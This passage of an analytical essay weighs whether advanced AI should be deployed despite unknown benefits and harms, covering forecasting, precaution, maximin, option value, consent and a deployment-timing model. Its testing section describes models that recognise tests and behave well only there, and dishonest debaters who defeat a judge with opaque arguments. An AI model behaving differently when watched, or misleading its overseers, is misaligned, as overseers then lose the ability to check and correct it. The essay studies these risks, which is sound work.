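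DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone who will ever live gives people no justified preference for any action over any other. That includes campaigning for a pause, which MacAskill fears might let less careful developers catch up. DiGiovanni modelled one project to make AI safer and found that its effect was positive on some reasonable estimates and negative on others.

So cluelessness is an awkward basis for arguing that unknown benefits can't justify deployment. If people can't predict what advanced AI would bring over the next million years, they can't predict what a world without it would bring either.

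The argument may prove too much, because it may also apply to ordinary decisions. Greaves notes that people face the same conflict of incommensurable reasons when they choose a degree, decide whether to have children or wonder about giving up caffeine, and most of them manage. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday life people understand how things work and have a record of success in similar cases, but they have neither for the fate of the universe. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear at what point understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. *Beyond Intervention and Inaction* accepts all of DiGiovanni's premises but says he has overlooked a kind of action that impartial concern could still recommend.

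DiGiovanni still thinks that some things matter. Even if he is right, people can be guided by honesty, compassion and the consequences they can judge. The most ordinary objection to dangerous AI, that it could kill people, therefore still applies. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasons that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure counts only people alive today. People can think those deaths would be bad without a theory of the far future, but they still need some idea of how likely the deaths are.

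### How well have forecasters done?

The best organised attempt to find out is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear war or pathogens. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed teams whose members tried to persuade one another. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for distant questions the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

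The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, superforecasters said 0.38% and AI specialists said 3%, about eight times as much. Months of discussion and an incentive to persuade did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checked the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert had expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Across four questions about AI's performance on such tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and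 experts had given them 24.6%.

There is little evidence that the experts were also right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants with better short-term records didn't hold noticeably different views about long-term risk. Somebody could be good at predicting how quickly AI improves and bad at predicting whether it kills people. Still, part of the case for a very low risk this century was that powerful AI was a long way off, so the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate deserves less weight than it did in 2022.

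Views have not converged since. Irving gave his 50% in October 2026 and expected human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. In the same month, the psychologist Steven Pinker was giving reasons why AI might not be so dangerous, which Alexander (2026) attacked in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he should be. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, though he hopes AIs will find a solution.

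Even one person's estimates can differ widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, as calling a 10% risk over 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, but also as saying that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%.

These people are not a random sample, and averaging their estimates would hide the disagreement. A government that can't tell which of them to believe is in much the same position as the person with a set of probabilities. It might find that some policies, such as better security at AI laboratories, look good across the whole range, while deploying a superintelligence looks excellent on some estimates and reckless on others.

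### What testing can establish

Forecasting would matter less if people could test an AI system and see how it behaves, as aircraft makers test a wing by loading it until it breaks.

Tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a system lies or breaks rules in a test, its developers know that it can. If it completes 10,000 test tasks without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. A system that does a million such tasks a day could still fail up to about 300 times daily. This calculation only works if the tests are a fair sample of what the system will later face.

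That assumption is weak for advanced AI, partly because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, its developers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere.

A model can also misbehave in new situations without recognising any test. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, which it did fairly well. When they also taught it to write poems, it would readily write viciously racist ones. The team could fix this because they saw the poems and tried again.

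Irving worries that the move to superintelligence will be a much larger change of situation, and that a bad result may leave nobody to try again. All the evidence so far comes from systems that are weaker than humans in many ways and that humans can more or less supervise. A system that could actually take over would have options that no earlier system had. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

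Some developers have more faith that good behaviour will carry over. Irving recalls disagreeing with Amodei about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought that if developers train a model on good behaviour and then make it more capable, it will generalise in the right direction. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better and that the companies' methods could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that they will. A physicist would answer the question by running the experiment, but people are still deciding whether to run this one.

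Developers can learn something beforehand by studying their most advanced models. Researchers can build small experiments around a problem they expect superintelligence to cause, or analyse it mathematically. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure whether advanced AI is safe. Bostrom's proposal to pause once a system is finished also depends on how much testing would reveal. Such work can reduce the uncertainty and could expose a plan that is bound to fail, but it can't show how a superintelligence would behave over decades in a society it has helped to change.

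Irving and Cowen therefore both think the important questions will stay open until after people have to act. Cowen takes this as a reason to stop arguing about doom and go ahead, while Irving takes it as a reason to pause now. People could learn from their mistakes with fire but may not be able to with superintelligence, which favours Irving's view. But his 50% estimate is a judgement on unsettled questions, and someone who judged them differently could accept everything he says about testing and still not want a pause.

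If we ask a more capable AI whether a path is safe, having a second AI argue the other side may not reveal whether the first one's reasoning is sound. Beth Barnes tested this kind of debate with humans at OpenAI. Pairs of people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers, and one person in each pair defended a false answer. The dishonest debaters found they could win by building an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the flaw. The honest debaters could say only that there was a flaw somewhere, and their opponents could ask where. Irving says nobody has a good solution to this yet.

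## Why might unknown benefits not justify deployment?

If nobody can predict what advanced AI will do, it could bring both benefits and harms that nobody has thought of. Anyone who wants to hold it back because of the unknown harms therefore needs a reason to give them more weight than the unknown benefits. Philosophers have offered several independent reasons. These concern which forecasts to take seriously, how to choose without probabilities, which mistakes people can undo, and who gets a say.

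### Why heed the gloomier forecast?

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology lets people change the future far more than they can predict it. He thought that when forecasts disagree, people should "give ear to those that warn catastrophe". In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019), Bertrand Guillaume connects this advice with Jonas's belief that uncertainty about technology on this scale would never go away. If Jonas was right, people who wait for proof that a technology is dangerous may not get it until a disaster happens.

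Jonas argued that it would be unjust to mock alarmists later because things turned out well, since "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). This is fair, but it makes alarmists hard to prove wrong. If governments stop AI development and no disaster follows, nobody will know whether the alarmists saved everyone or were wrong all along.

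Critics object that people who always give extra weight to pessimistic evidence will end up with false beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the reply that scientists want the truth while regulators want to prevent harm, so the two can reasonably use different standards. For example, toxicologists usually set a limit for people by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100, even though they don't believe that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. Similarly, a government can plan for an AI catastrophe even if it thinks one is unlikely.

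Some historical evidence supports leaning towards caution. By the time regulators accepted that asbestos causes lung disease, it was too late to prevent severe damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel found that delays like this have often done serious and lasting harm. He also looked at supposed cases of excessive caution and found that in many of them governments had not regulated at all. In most of the others the measures were mild, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

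However, this record may make caution look better than it is. *‘We simply do not know’* (Sunstein, 2024), an essay by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, points out that two examples other writers had given of where extreme precaution makes sense, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. The harm done by too much caution is also harder to see. Doctors can count deaths from asbestos, for example, but if a government keeps a crop off the market, nobody can identify the people who went hungry as a result.

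Jonas went further than most advocates of precaution. Under the usual precautionary principle, governments take provisional measures and revise them as the science improves. For Jonas, the duty to take precautions is absolute, and the mere possibility of catastrophe triggers it. No test could rule out that possibility for advanced AI, so his version would probably forbid deployment permanently. It would also forbid abstaining, since a plague could kill everyone unless AI finds the cure. A usable rule therefore has to ignore threats that are merely conceivable.

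### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a rule in 2006. He imagines a choice between two options when you have no idea how likely each outcome is. With option A, you either get $100 or get shot. With option B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B, which is also the maximin choice because its worst outcome is less bad.

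Maximin gives silly results in other cases. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, the rule favours the first, although the second could pay more than twice as much and its worst result is only slightly worse. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which he took largely from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
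3. The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats are realistic.

Advanced AI comes close to meeting the first condition. Well-informed people put the risk of extinction anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that there are cases where probabilities can't be assigned, because we can treat people as if they gave a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strange noises, but this wouldn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He concedes that total ignorance is rare and that people can often give at least a range. If everyone agreed that the risk from AI was between 0.02% and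 0.05%, it would be extreme to insist on maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but nobody has established a range nearly that narrow.

People who can assign probabilities can still give extra weight to the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown odds from risk avoidance. A risk-avoidant person can accept that the chance of ruin is exactly 10% and still give that outcome more than 10% of the weight in their decision.

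The fourth condition looks easy to meet. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) notes that the threat of extinction is credible enough that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement about it. Nearly everyone finds extinction unacceptable, but the third condition also requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. If an engineered pathogen could kill everyone in a world without advanced AI, both options have the same worst case, and maximin doesn't favour either.

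The second condition is the hardest to meet. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments care so little about such costs, and says eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A cure for motor neurone disease, for example, would matter a great deal to someone who has it.

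The fact that many of AI's benefits are unknown doesn't help meet Gardiner's condition, which requires indifference to those benefits. People can care about a benefit they can't specify, just as someone who inherits a locked safe may care very much about what's in it without being able to describe the contents.

The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain could outweigh them. This makes the argument apply to AI, but if it covers every risk of such an outcome, however small, it also rules out everyday actions. People accept a tiny risk of death whenever they cross the road to buy a newspaper. Häggström suggests that crossing a road also carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and nobody thinks that is a reason to stay at home.

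Sunstein ends up with a weaker version, in which he thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains don't differ hugely, and following the rule doesn't cause extreme losses. AI doesn't meet the second condition if superintelligence would be as beneficial as its supporters hope. He still names AI among the threats that can justify strong protective measures when the probabilities are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

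He also mentions experiments in which people chose rules for distributing income. Most rejected the rule that does best for the worst off and preferred to maximise the average income, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. The equivalent for AI would be to pursue the benefits as long as the risk of ruin stays below some limit, which somebody would have to choose.

### What is waiting worth?

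The case for holding back is stronger if people can still get the benefits later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when people are uncertain about the results of their options, might learn more later, and can't reverse at least one of the options. For example, the owner of a rainforest who leaves it standing can still clear it next year, but can't undo clearing it. The owner should therefore count this extra value, called option value, in favour of leaving it standing, even if they aren't averse to risk.

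Suppose deploying an AI system has a 90% chance of success, worth 100, and a 10% chance of ruin, worth −500. Never deploying it is worth 0. The expected value of deploying it now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so deploying is better if the only choices are now and never.

Now suppose that people can wait and that waiting will reveal whether the system is safe. There is a 90% chance that they find it safe, deploy it and get 100, and a 10% chance that they find it dangerous, scrap it and get 0. Waiting is therefore worth 90 minus the loss from delay, which is better than deploying now as long as that loss is less than 50. If waiting reveals nothing, they will face the same gamble later, so waiting is worth 40 minus the loss from delay, and they should have deployed at once.

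Real research would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous systems but also wrongly fails 20% of safe ones. Waiting for it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 = 62, minus the losses from the delay, so people should wait if those losses are below 22. But if dangerous systems learn to recognise the test and it catches only 10% of them, about 95% of the systems that fail would be safe, and it would be better to deploy even those. The test would then never change anyone's decision, so it would not be worth waiting for.

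The case for waiting also holds for people who prefer to minimise regret rather than maximise expected value. Regret here means the difference between what they get and the best they could have got. In the example, deploying now risks a regret of 500, and never deploying risks a regret of 100. If waiting reveals the truth, the largest possible regret is the loss from the delay.

The argument assumes that people will learn something useful while they wait and that the benefits will still be available afterwards.

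People could learn a lot from a pause if researchers used it to develop better ways to inspect AI systems, but they would learn very little if those researchers all left for other work. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that some harm is inevitable as society learns about new AI applications and how people use them. If people can learn about a system only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. This is a good argument for releasing a chatbot, but a much weaker one for releasing a superintelligence whose first serious mistake might be fatal. People can also learn from weaker systems already in use while they hold back a stronger one.

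It's also hard to say how long to wait. Sunstein cites guidance that allowed American regulators to defer a decision until they had better data, but warned that delay has costs too. Regulators could in principle compare the costs and benefits of delay, but Sunstein says they usually can't, because they lack the very information they would be waiting for.

Many of the benefits of advanced AI would still be available after a delay, including any that nobody has imagined yet. A cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would be as useful to patients in 2050 as to patients in 2030. But a cure can't help people who die before it arrives, and a permanent pause would deny the benefits to everyone.

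Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy and argue that humanity would lose the benefits by rushing. In the example, deploying now is worse than never deploying if the chance of success is below about 83%. With Irving's figure of 50%, deploying now is worth −200. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance is far lower than that, so they see no conflict between wanting the benefits and wanting to stop.

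Yudkowsky and Soares even suggest that doctors could preserve dying people's brains until medicine is good enough to revive them. An AI capable of offering immortality could almost surely revive them, they write. However, nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, and hardly anyone who dies today has arranged to preserve theirs, so nearly everyone who dies during a delay would lose the benefit.

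### Would the benefits arrive at all?

The example assumes that a safe system delivers everything people hope for. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) disputes this, arguing that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are good at different things. Similarly, a system could be far better than humans at some tasks but lack an ability that matters for solving human problems.

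The paper also argues that problems such as climate change persist partly because many people and organisations act in their own short-term interest. A solution would have to be effective, morally acceptable to everyone, and cheap and quick enough to carry out. There may be no such solution for a superintelligence to find. The paper concludes that the promised benefits are too speculative to justify serious risks, the main one being that building the AI would make climate change worse.

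The paper's doubts about whether AI can become much more capable have held up poorly. Its argument about coordination has held up better, but it applies to some benefits more than others. A superintelligence that designs a climate treaty has to persuade most people to act against their interests, which isn't necessary if it designs a cheap vaccine.

Doubts about the benefits can change the decision without changing the estimate of the danger. Suppose the system in the example still has a 90% chance of being safe, but a safe system has only a 50% chance of delivering the benefit worth 100 and otherwise changes nothing. Deploying now is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 50 = −5. An unknown benefit still has some value, but people should discount it by the chance that it never comes.

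### Risking other people's lives

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Writing in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, Häggström compares this with Altman's decision about whether to release the model. A new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also endanger eight billion people instead of four, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. Unlike the taxi driver, Altman also doesn't ask the people he might endanger.

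The world's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 is weak evidence that the decision was acceptable, since a driver who jumps the bridge will also usually survive. The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent. Manhattan Project physicists investigated beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They judged it very unlikely, and the test went ahead even though their report said that further work was "highly desirable".

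Some risk must be small enough to accept. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this figure deserves serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to well-known paradoxes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%, because he thinks humanity faces many other threats that AI might help against.

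A limit like this has to cover all of AI development. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. Häggström doesn't give his own limit, but he puts the current risk in double digits and considers that far too high.

Unlike the passengers in the taxi, the world's population can't refuse the risk. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient may say no. If everyone had that right over AI, a single refusal would stop it, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects in history. Without that right, some people will bear a risk they never agreed to. Häggström therefore wants democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says no country has come close to this.

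Consent is also harder to obtain when nobody can specify the benefits. A surgeon who can't say what an operation is for can hardly ask a patient to agree to it. But people volunteer for early drug trials knowing the drug may do nothing for them, so voters could knowingly accept uncertain benefits too. They would need honest information about how uncertain the benefits are, but companies that would profit from deployment have an incentive to exaggerate the benefits.

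Even a democratic vote wouldn't mean that everyone at risk had consented. A narrow majority could vote to risk the lives of everyone who voted against deployment, and of children who couldn't vote. An American election would also decide for people in Kenya and Peru, who would bear the same risk of extinction and might wait longer for the benefits.

Restraint also harms people who haven't agreed to it. A woman with terminal cancer might gladly take a 10% risk of death for a good chance of a cure, and a ban on deployment would deny her that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families in severe danger for such a cure. A company that deploys a superintelligence for her sake risks her grandchildren's lives as well as hers, whereas taking an experimental drug would risk only her own.

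This reply is strongest for people who think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. On that view, a government does something worse if it lets a company kill people by deploying AI than if it delays AI and lets people die of cancer. Many consequentialists reject this distinction and would compare the number of deaths. For them, consent matters mainly because people who bear a risk tend to be more careful about it than people who profit from it.

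### Does precaution forbid doing nothing too?

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) makes the best-known objection to precaution. A strong version of the precautionary principle requires regulation whenever an activity might threaten health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation would be expensive. But regulation can threaten these too, and so can doing nothing. Sunstein concludes that the principle is "literally paralyzing", because it forbids every option. Applied to AI, it would forbid deployment because AI might kill people, but also forbid a ban because people might die of diseases that AI would have cured.

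He thinks people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and worry about whatever comes easily to mind. A killer robot from a film is easier to picture than someone who dies of a stroke in 2045 because a treatment came ten years late.

These biases may explain some of the fear of AI, but they don't show that the fear is mistaken. The same biases can also make people complacent. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so people have no such event to remember and may take the possibility less seriously than they should.

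Defenders of precaution can avoid the paralysis by adopting a narrower principle. Steel requires that a version of the principle not forbid the precaution it recommends. For example, a rule might forbid any action that carries more than a 1% risk of human extinction. If deploying a superintelligence carries a 10% risk and waiting five years carries a 0.5% risk, the rule forbids deployment and allows the wait. It would forbid both only if waiting also carried more than a 1% risk. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a rule against all risks, but his followers would need evidence about how dangerous the world is without advanced AI to defeat this narrower rule.

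A narrow rule can still be too expensive if many dangers fall under it. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and spends heavily to eliminate each one. It might have nothing left to spend on harms that are less terrible but almost certain. Restraint on AI would reduce growth instead of using up public money, but that growth could have paid for hospitals and flood defences.

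Another objection is that unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out, so people should decide based on what they know. This would be a reasonable rule of thumb if deployment were reversible, although people who worry about cluelessness doubt that the unknowns fully cancel out.

Deploying advanced AI may be irreversible, which gives people a reason to delay even if its unknown harms and benefits are equally large and equally likely. If they wait, they can still deploy it when they discover a major benefit, but once they have deployed it, they may be unable to withdraw it if they discover a fatal flaw. This doesn't justify delaying forever, because people would then never get the benefits.

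The last objection, that the present is not an acceptable minimum, rests on Bostrom's comparison with surgery for a fatal illness. The comparison fits individuals better than it fits humanity as a whole. Each person now alive has a fatal condition, but humanity has none that will obviously kill it soon, and it has survived for about 300,000 years as generations died and were replaced. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can therefore accept the present as a tolerable minimum, because it leaves open the chance of doing better later. The present is much less tolerable to someone who cares only about people alive now, especially if that person is old.

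### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence doesn't settle whether an AI system is safe to deploy, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The Wingspread statement, agreed on by a group of scientists, officials and environmentalists in 1998, places that burden on those who propose a dangerous activity rather than on the public. Häggström wants AI developers to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, doubts that the precautionary principle helps much with AI because the facts are so uncertain. But that uncertainty is why people need a burden of proof, since they could decide from the facts alone if the facts were clear.

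In the United States, for example, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. In countries that allowed it, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. But such caution can also lead to deaths. In the 1980s, people dying of AIDS protested that the agency was withholding drugs they would gladly have risked taking, and the agency sped up its procedures.

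Drug regulators don't approve drugs for unspecified benefits, which supports the claim that unknown benefits don't justify deployment. But regulators ask for much less than a description of a good life. A company might have to show that its pill lowers blood pressure, for example, but it doesn't have to know what patients will do with their extra years. An AI developer could meet a similar standard by showing that its system cures a particular disease at an acceptable risk.

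The developer of a superintelligence would find it much harder than a drug developer to show that the risk is acceptable. A drug trial starts with a few volunteers, compares them with people who didn't take the drug, and can stop if they fall ill. A superintelligence could affect everyone on the planet, which would leave no one to compare them with. Testing can also cause harm, so deployment is an imperfect place to draw the line. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007) describes a 2006 drug trial that left six healthy volunteers critically ill.

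The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. In Nautilus magazine, Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argue that companies should have to prove their AI is safe, and that probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are this high. No drug has ever met such a standard. Hunt and Yampolskiy also believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because humans can't reliably explain or predict the decisions of something much smarter than themselves. If they are right, no company could meet the standard, and their proposal amounts to a permanent ban. A conditional delay requires a standard that a safe system could meet.

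The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns. A company that may sell a product until somebody proves it harmful has a reason not to look for problems, while one that has to demonstrate safety first has a reason to pay for the research. People would therefore probably learn more from a pause that let AI companies resume only once they had produced evidence of safety than from one that expired after five years.

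## Would advanced AI reduce existential risk overall?

A government that bans superintelligence because it might kill everyone also has to consider other threats to humanity's survival. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could happen during the ban, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent both. If it did, deploying it would carry a transition risk but end the background risk. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival could therefore support deployment.

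The argument that advanced AI would reduce existential risk overall is harder for advocates of restraint to answer than a list of cures. They can reply to the list that no cure is worth a risk of extinction, but that reply doesn't work if AI makes extinction less likely. The argument also doesn't require anyone to describe a good future, because people have to survive to have any future.

### Which dangerous technology should come first?

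Early versions of the argument were about nanotechnology, which some writers feared would produce tiny machines that copied themselves until they had consumed every living thing. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk anyway. A superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence first, "with great care, as soon as possible".

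Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If superintelligence comes first and then makes nanotechnology safe, its chance of survival is 80%.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He thought an AI reliably friendly to humans would help with nearly any other problem, so people should prefer to face AI before any other technology that could cause a catastrophe. He also doubted that people could rely on ordinary defences, because weapons have usually come before the defences against them. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

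Bostrom asked for great care, and Yudkowsky preferred developing superintelligence before nanotechnology only if all else was equal. Suppose that getting superintelligence first means finishing it ten years earlier, with less safety research. If this raises its risk from 20% to more than 28%, humanity would do better to face nanotechnology first.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that people can change the order in which dangerous technologies arrive without rushing AI, by slowing down the others. For example, governments could require companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders. This would delay homemade plagues without shortening the time for AI safety research.

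By 2014, when he published *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was less keen on speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, he thought the risk of waiting was low compared with the risk from AI itself. He therefore thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad from an impersonal point of view, since it would bring superintelligence sooner.

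### How could superintelligence make people safer?

A superintelligence could reduce other risks in several ways, but each of them depends on more than intelligence.

AI systems could detect an unfamiliar virus in sewage and design a vaccine within hours, but vaccine design is already quick. Moderna finalised the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators didn't authorise it until December, and most of the time in between went on trials and manufacturing. A superintelligence might shorten the trials by predicting how a vaccine will behave in the body, if regulators trusted its predictions, but somebody would still have to build the factories, ideally before the outbreak.

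AI could also help to prevent wars that start by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed it was a false alarm. A more reliable system would make such errors rarer, but leaders would have to trust it in the few minutes available. However, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could also upset the balance of power and raise the odds of conflict between great powers. A country that expects its rival to build superintelligence first has a reason to attack while it still can. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance of AI, and hope the threat of sabotage will deter such bids.

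Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a more drastic possibility, in which a superintelligence develops weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". This would end the risk of nuclear war, but whoever controlled the weapons could also rule the world permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe if they ruled badly.

Better forecasts would help only if people acted on them. Specialists warned for years before Covid that countries weren't ready for a pandemic, and most governments did little about it. It's also hard to know which forecasts of rare disasters to trust. If one system's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and another's is 0.02%, many years will probably pass without one in either case, which gives little evidence about which estimate is better.

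Helping countries coordinate may be the most promising way to use advanced AI to reduce existential risk. Countries often refuse arms inspections because the inspectors might learn other military secrets. An AI inspector could look at everything, report only whether the country had broken the treaty, and delete what it had seen. This would work only if the governments involved wanted a treaty and were sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

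### When should people stop waiting?

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, the essay that uses 0.1% a year as an illustrative background risk, turns this trade-off into a rule. Call the background risk *h* a year. Suppose the transition risk is *r*₀ today and safety research reduces it at a steady rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *r* = *r*₀e^(−*kt*). Humanity survives the wait with probability e^(−*ht*) and then survives deployment with probability 1 − *r*. Its overall chance is

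P(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*₀e^(−*kt*)).

Waiting another year reduces the transition risk by about *kr*. It also exposes humanity to a background risk of *h*, but this only makes a difference if deployment would have gone well, so the cost is *h*(1 − *r*). People should keep waiting as long as *kr* is greater than *h*(1 − *r*). The two are equal when

*r* = *h*/(*h* + *k*),

and at that point people should deploy the superintelligence.

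Suppose the transition risk is 20% today and falls at a rate of 10% a year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and the transition risk takes about 30 years to fall to that level. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 96%, compared with 80% if it deploys superintelligence at once. If the background risk is 1% a year, the threshold is about 9%, the wait is about 8 years, and humanity's chance of surviving is 84%.

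Waiting too long can be worse than not waiting long enough. If people wait 30 years because they think the background risk is 0.1%, and it is really 1%, humanity's chance falls to 73%, lower than if they had deployed superintelligence immediately. If they think the risk is 1%, and it is really 0.1%, they wait only 8 years, and humanity's chance is about 90% instead of 96%.

A government may also worry more about its own survival than humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war that most of humanity would survive, it will want to deploy superintelligence once the transition risk falls to 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until it falls to 1%. Safety research can therefore backfire. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the transition risk from 12% to 8%, the government may deploy superintelligence when it would otherwise have waited.

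### How large is the background risk?

The answer depends heavily on *h*, which nobody can measure directly. The best-known estimates are those that Ord gave in *The Precipice* in 2020.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
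| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| AI that doesn't share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| All existential risks | 1 in 6 |

The risks other than AI add up to nearly 9% over the century, or about 0.09% a year, which is close to the essay's 0.1%. Nearly all of this comes from engineered pandemics and from technologies that are new or not yet imagined. Without those, the background risk would be only about 0.003% a year. Asteroids hardly affect the calculation, though they are an example of what AI might save people from.

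Ord says any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he didn't publish a new table. Doubling his figure for nuclear war would add only 0.001 percentage points to the yearly background risk.

Estimates of the transition risk vary even more. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave an average 18% chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and a later one in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Irving estimates the risk at about 50%. The next table shows how long people should wait if the transition risk today is 20% or 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year.

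| Background risk a year | Deploy when transition risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (Ord, without new technologies) | 0.03% | 64 years | 74 years |
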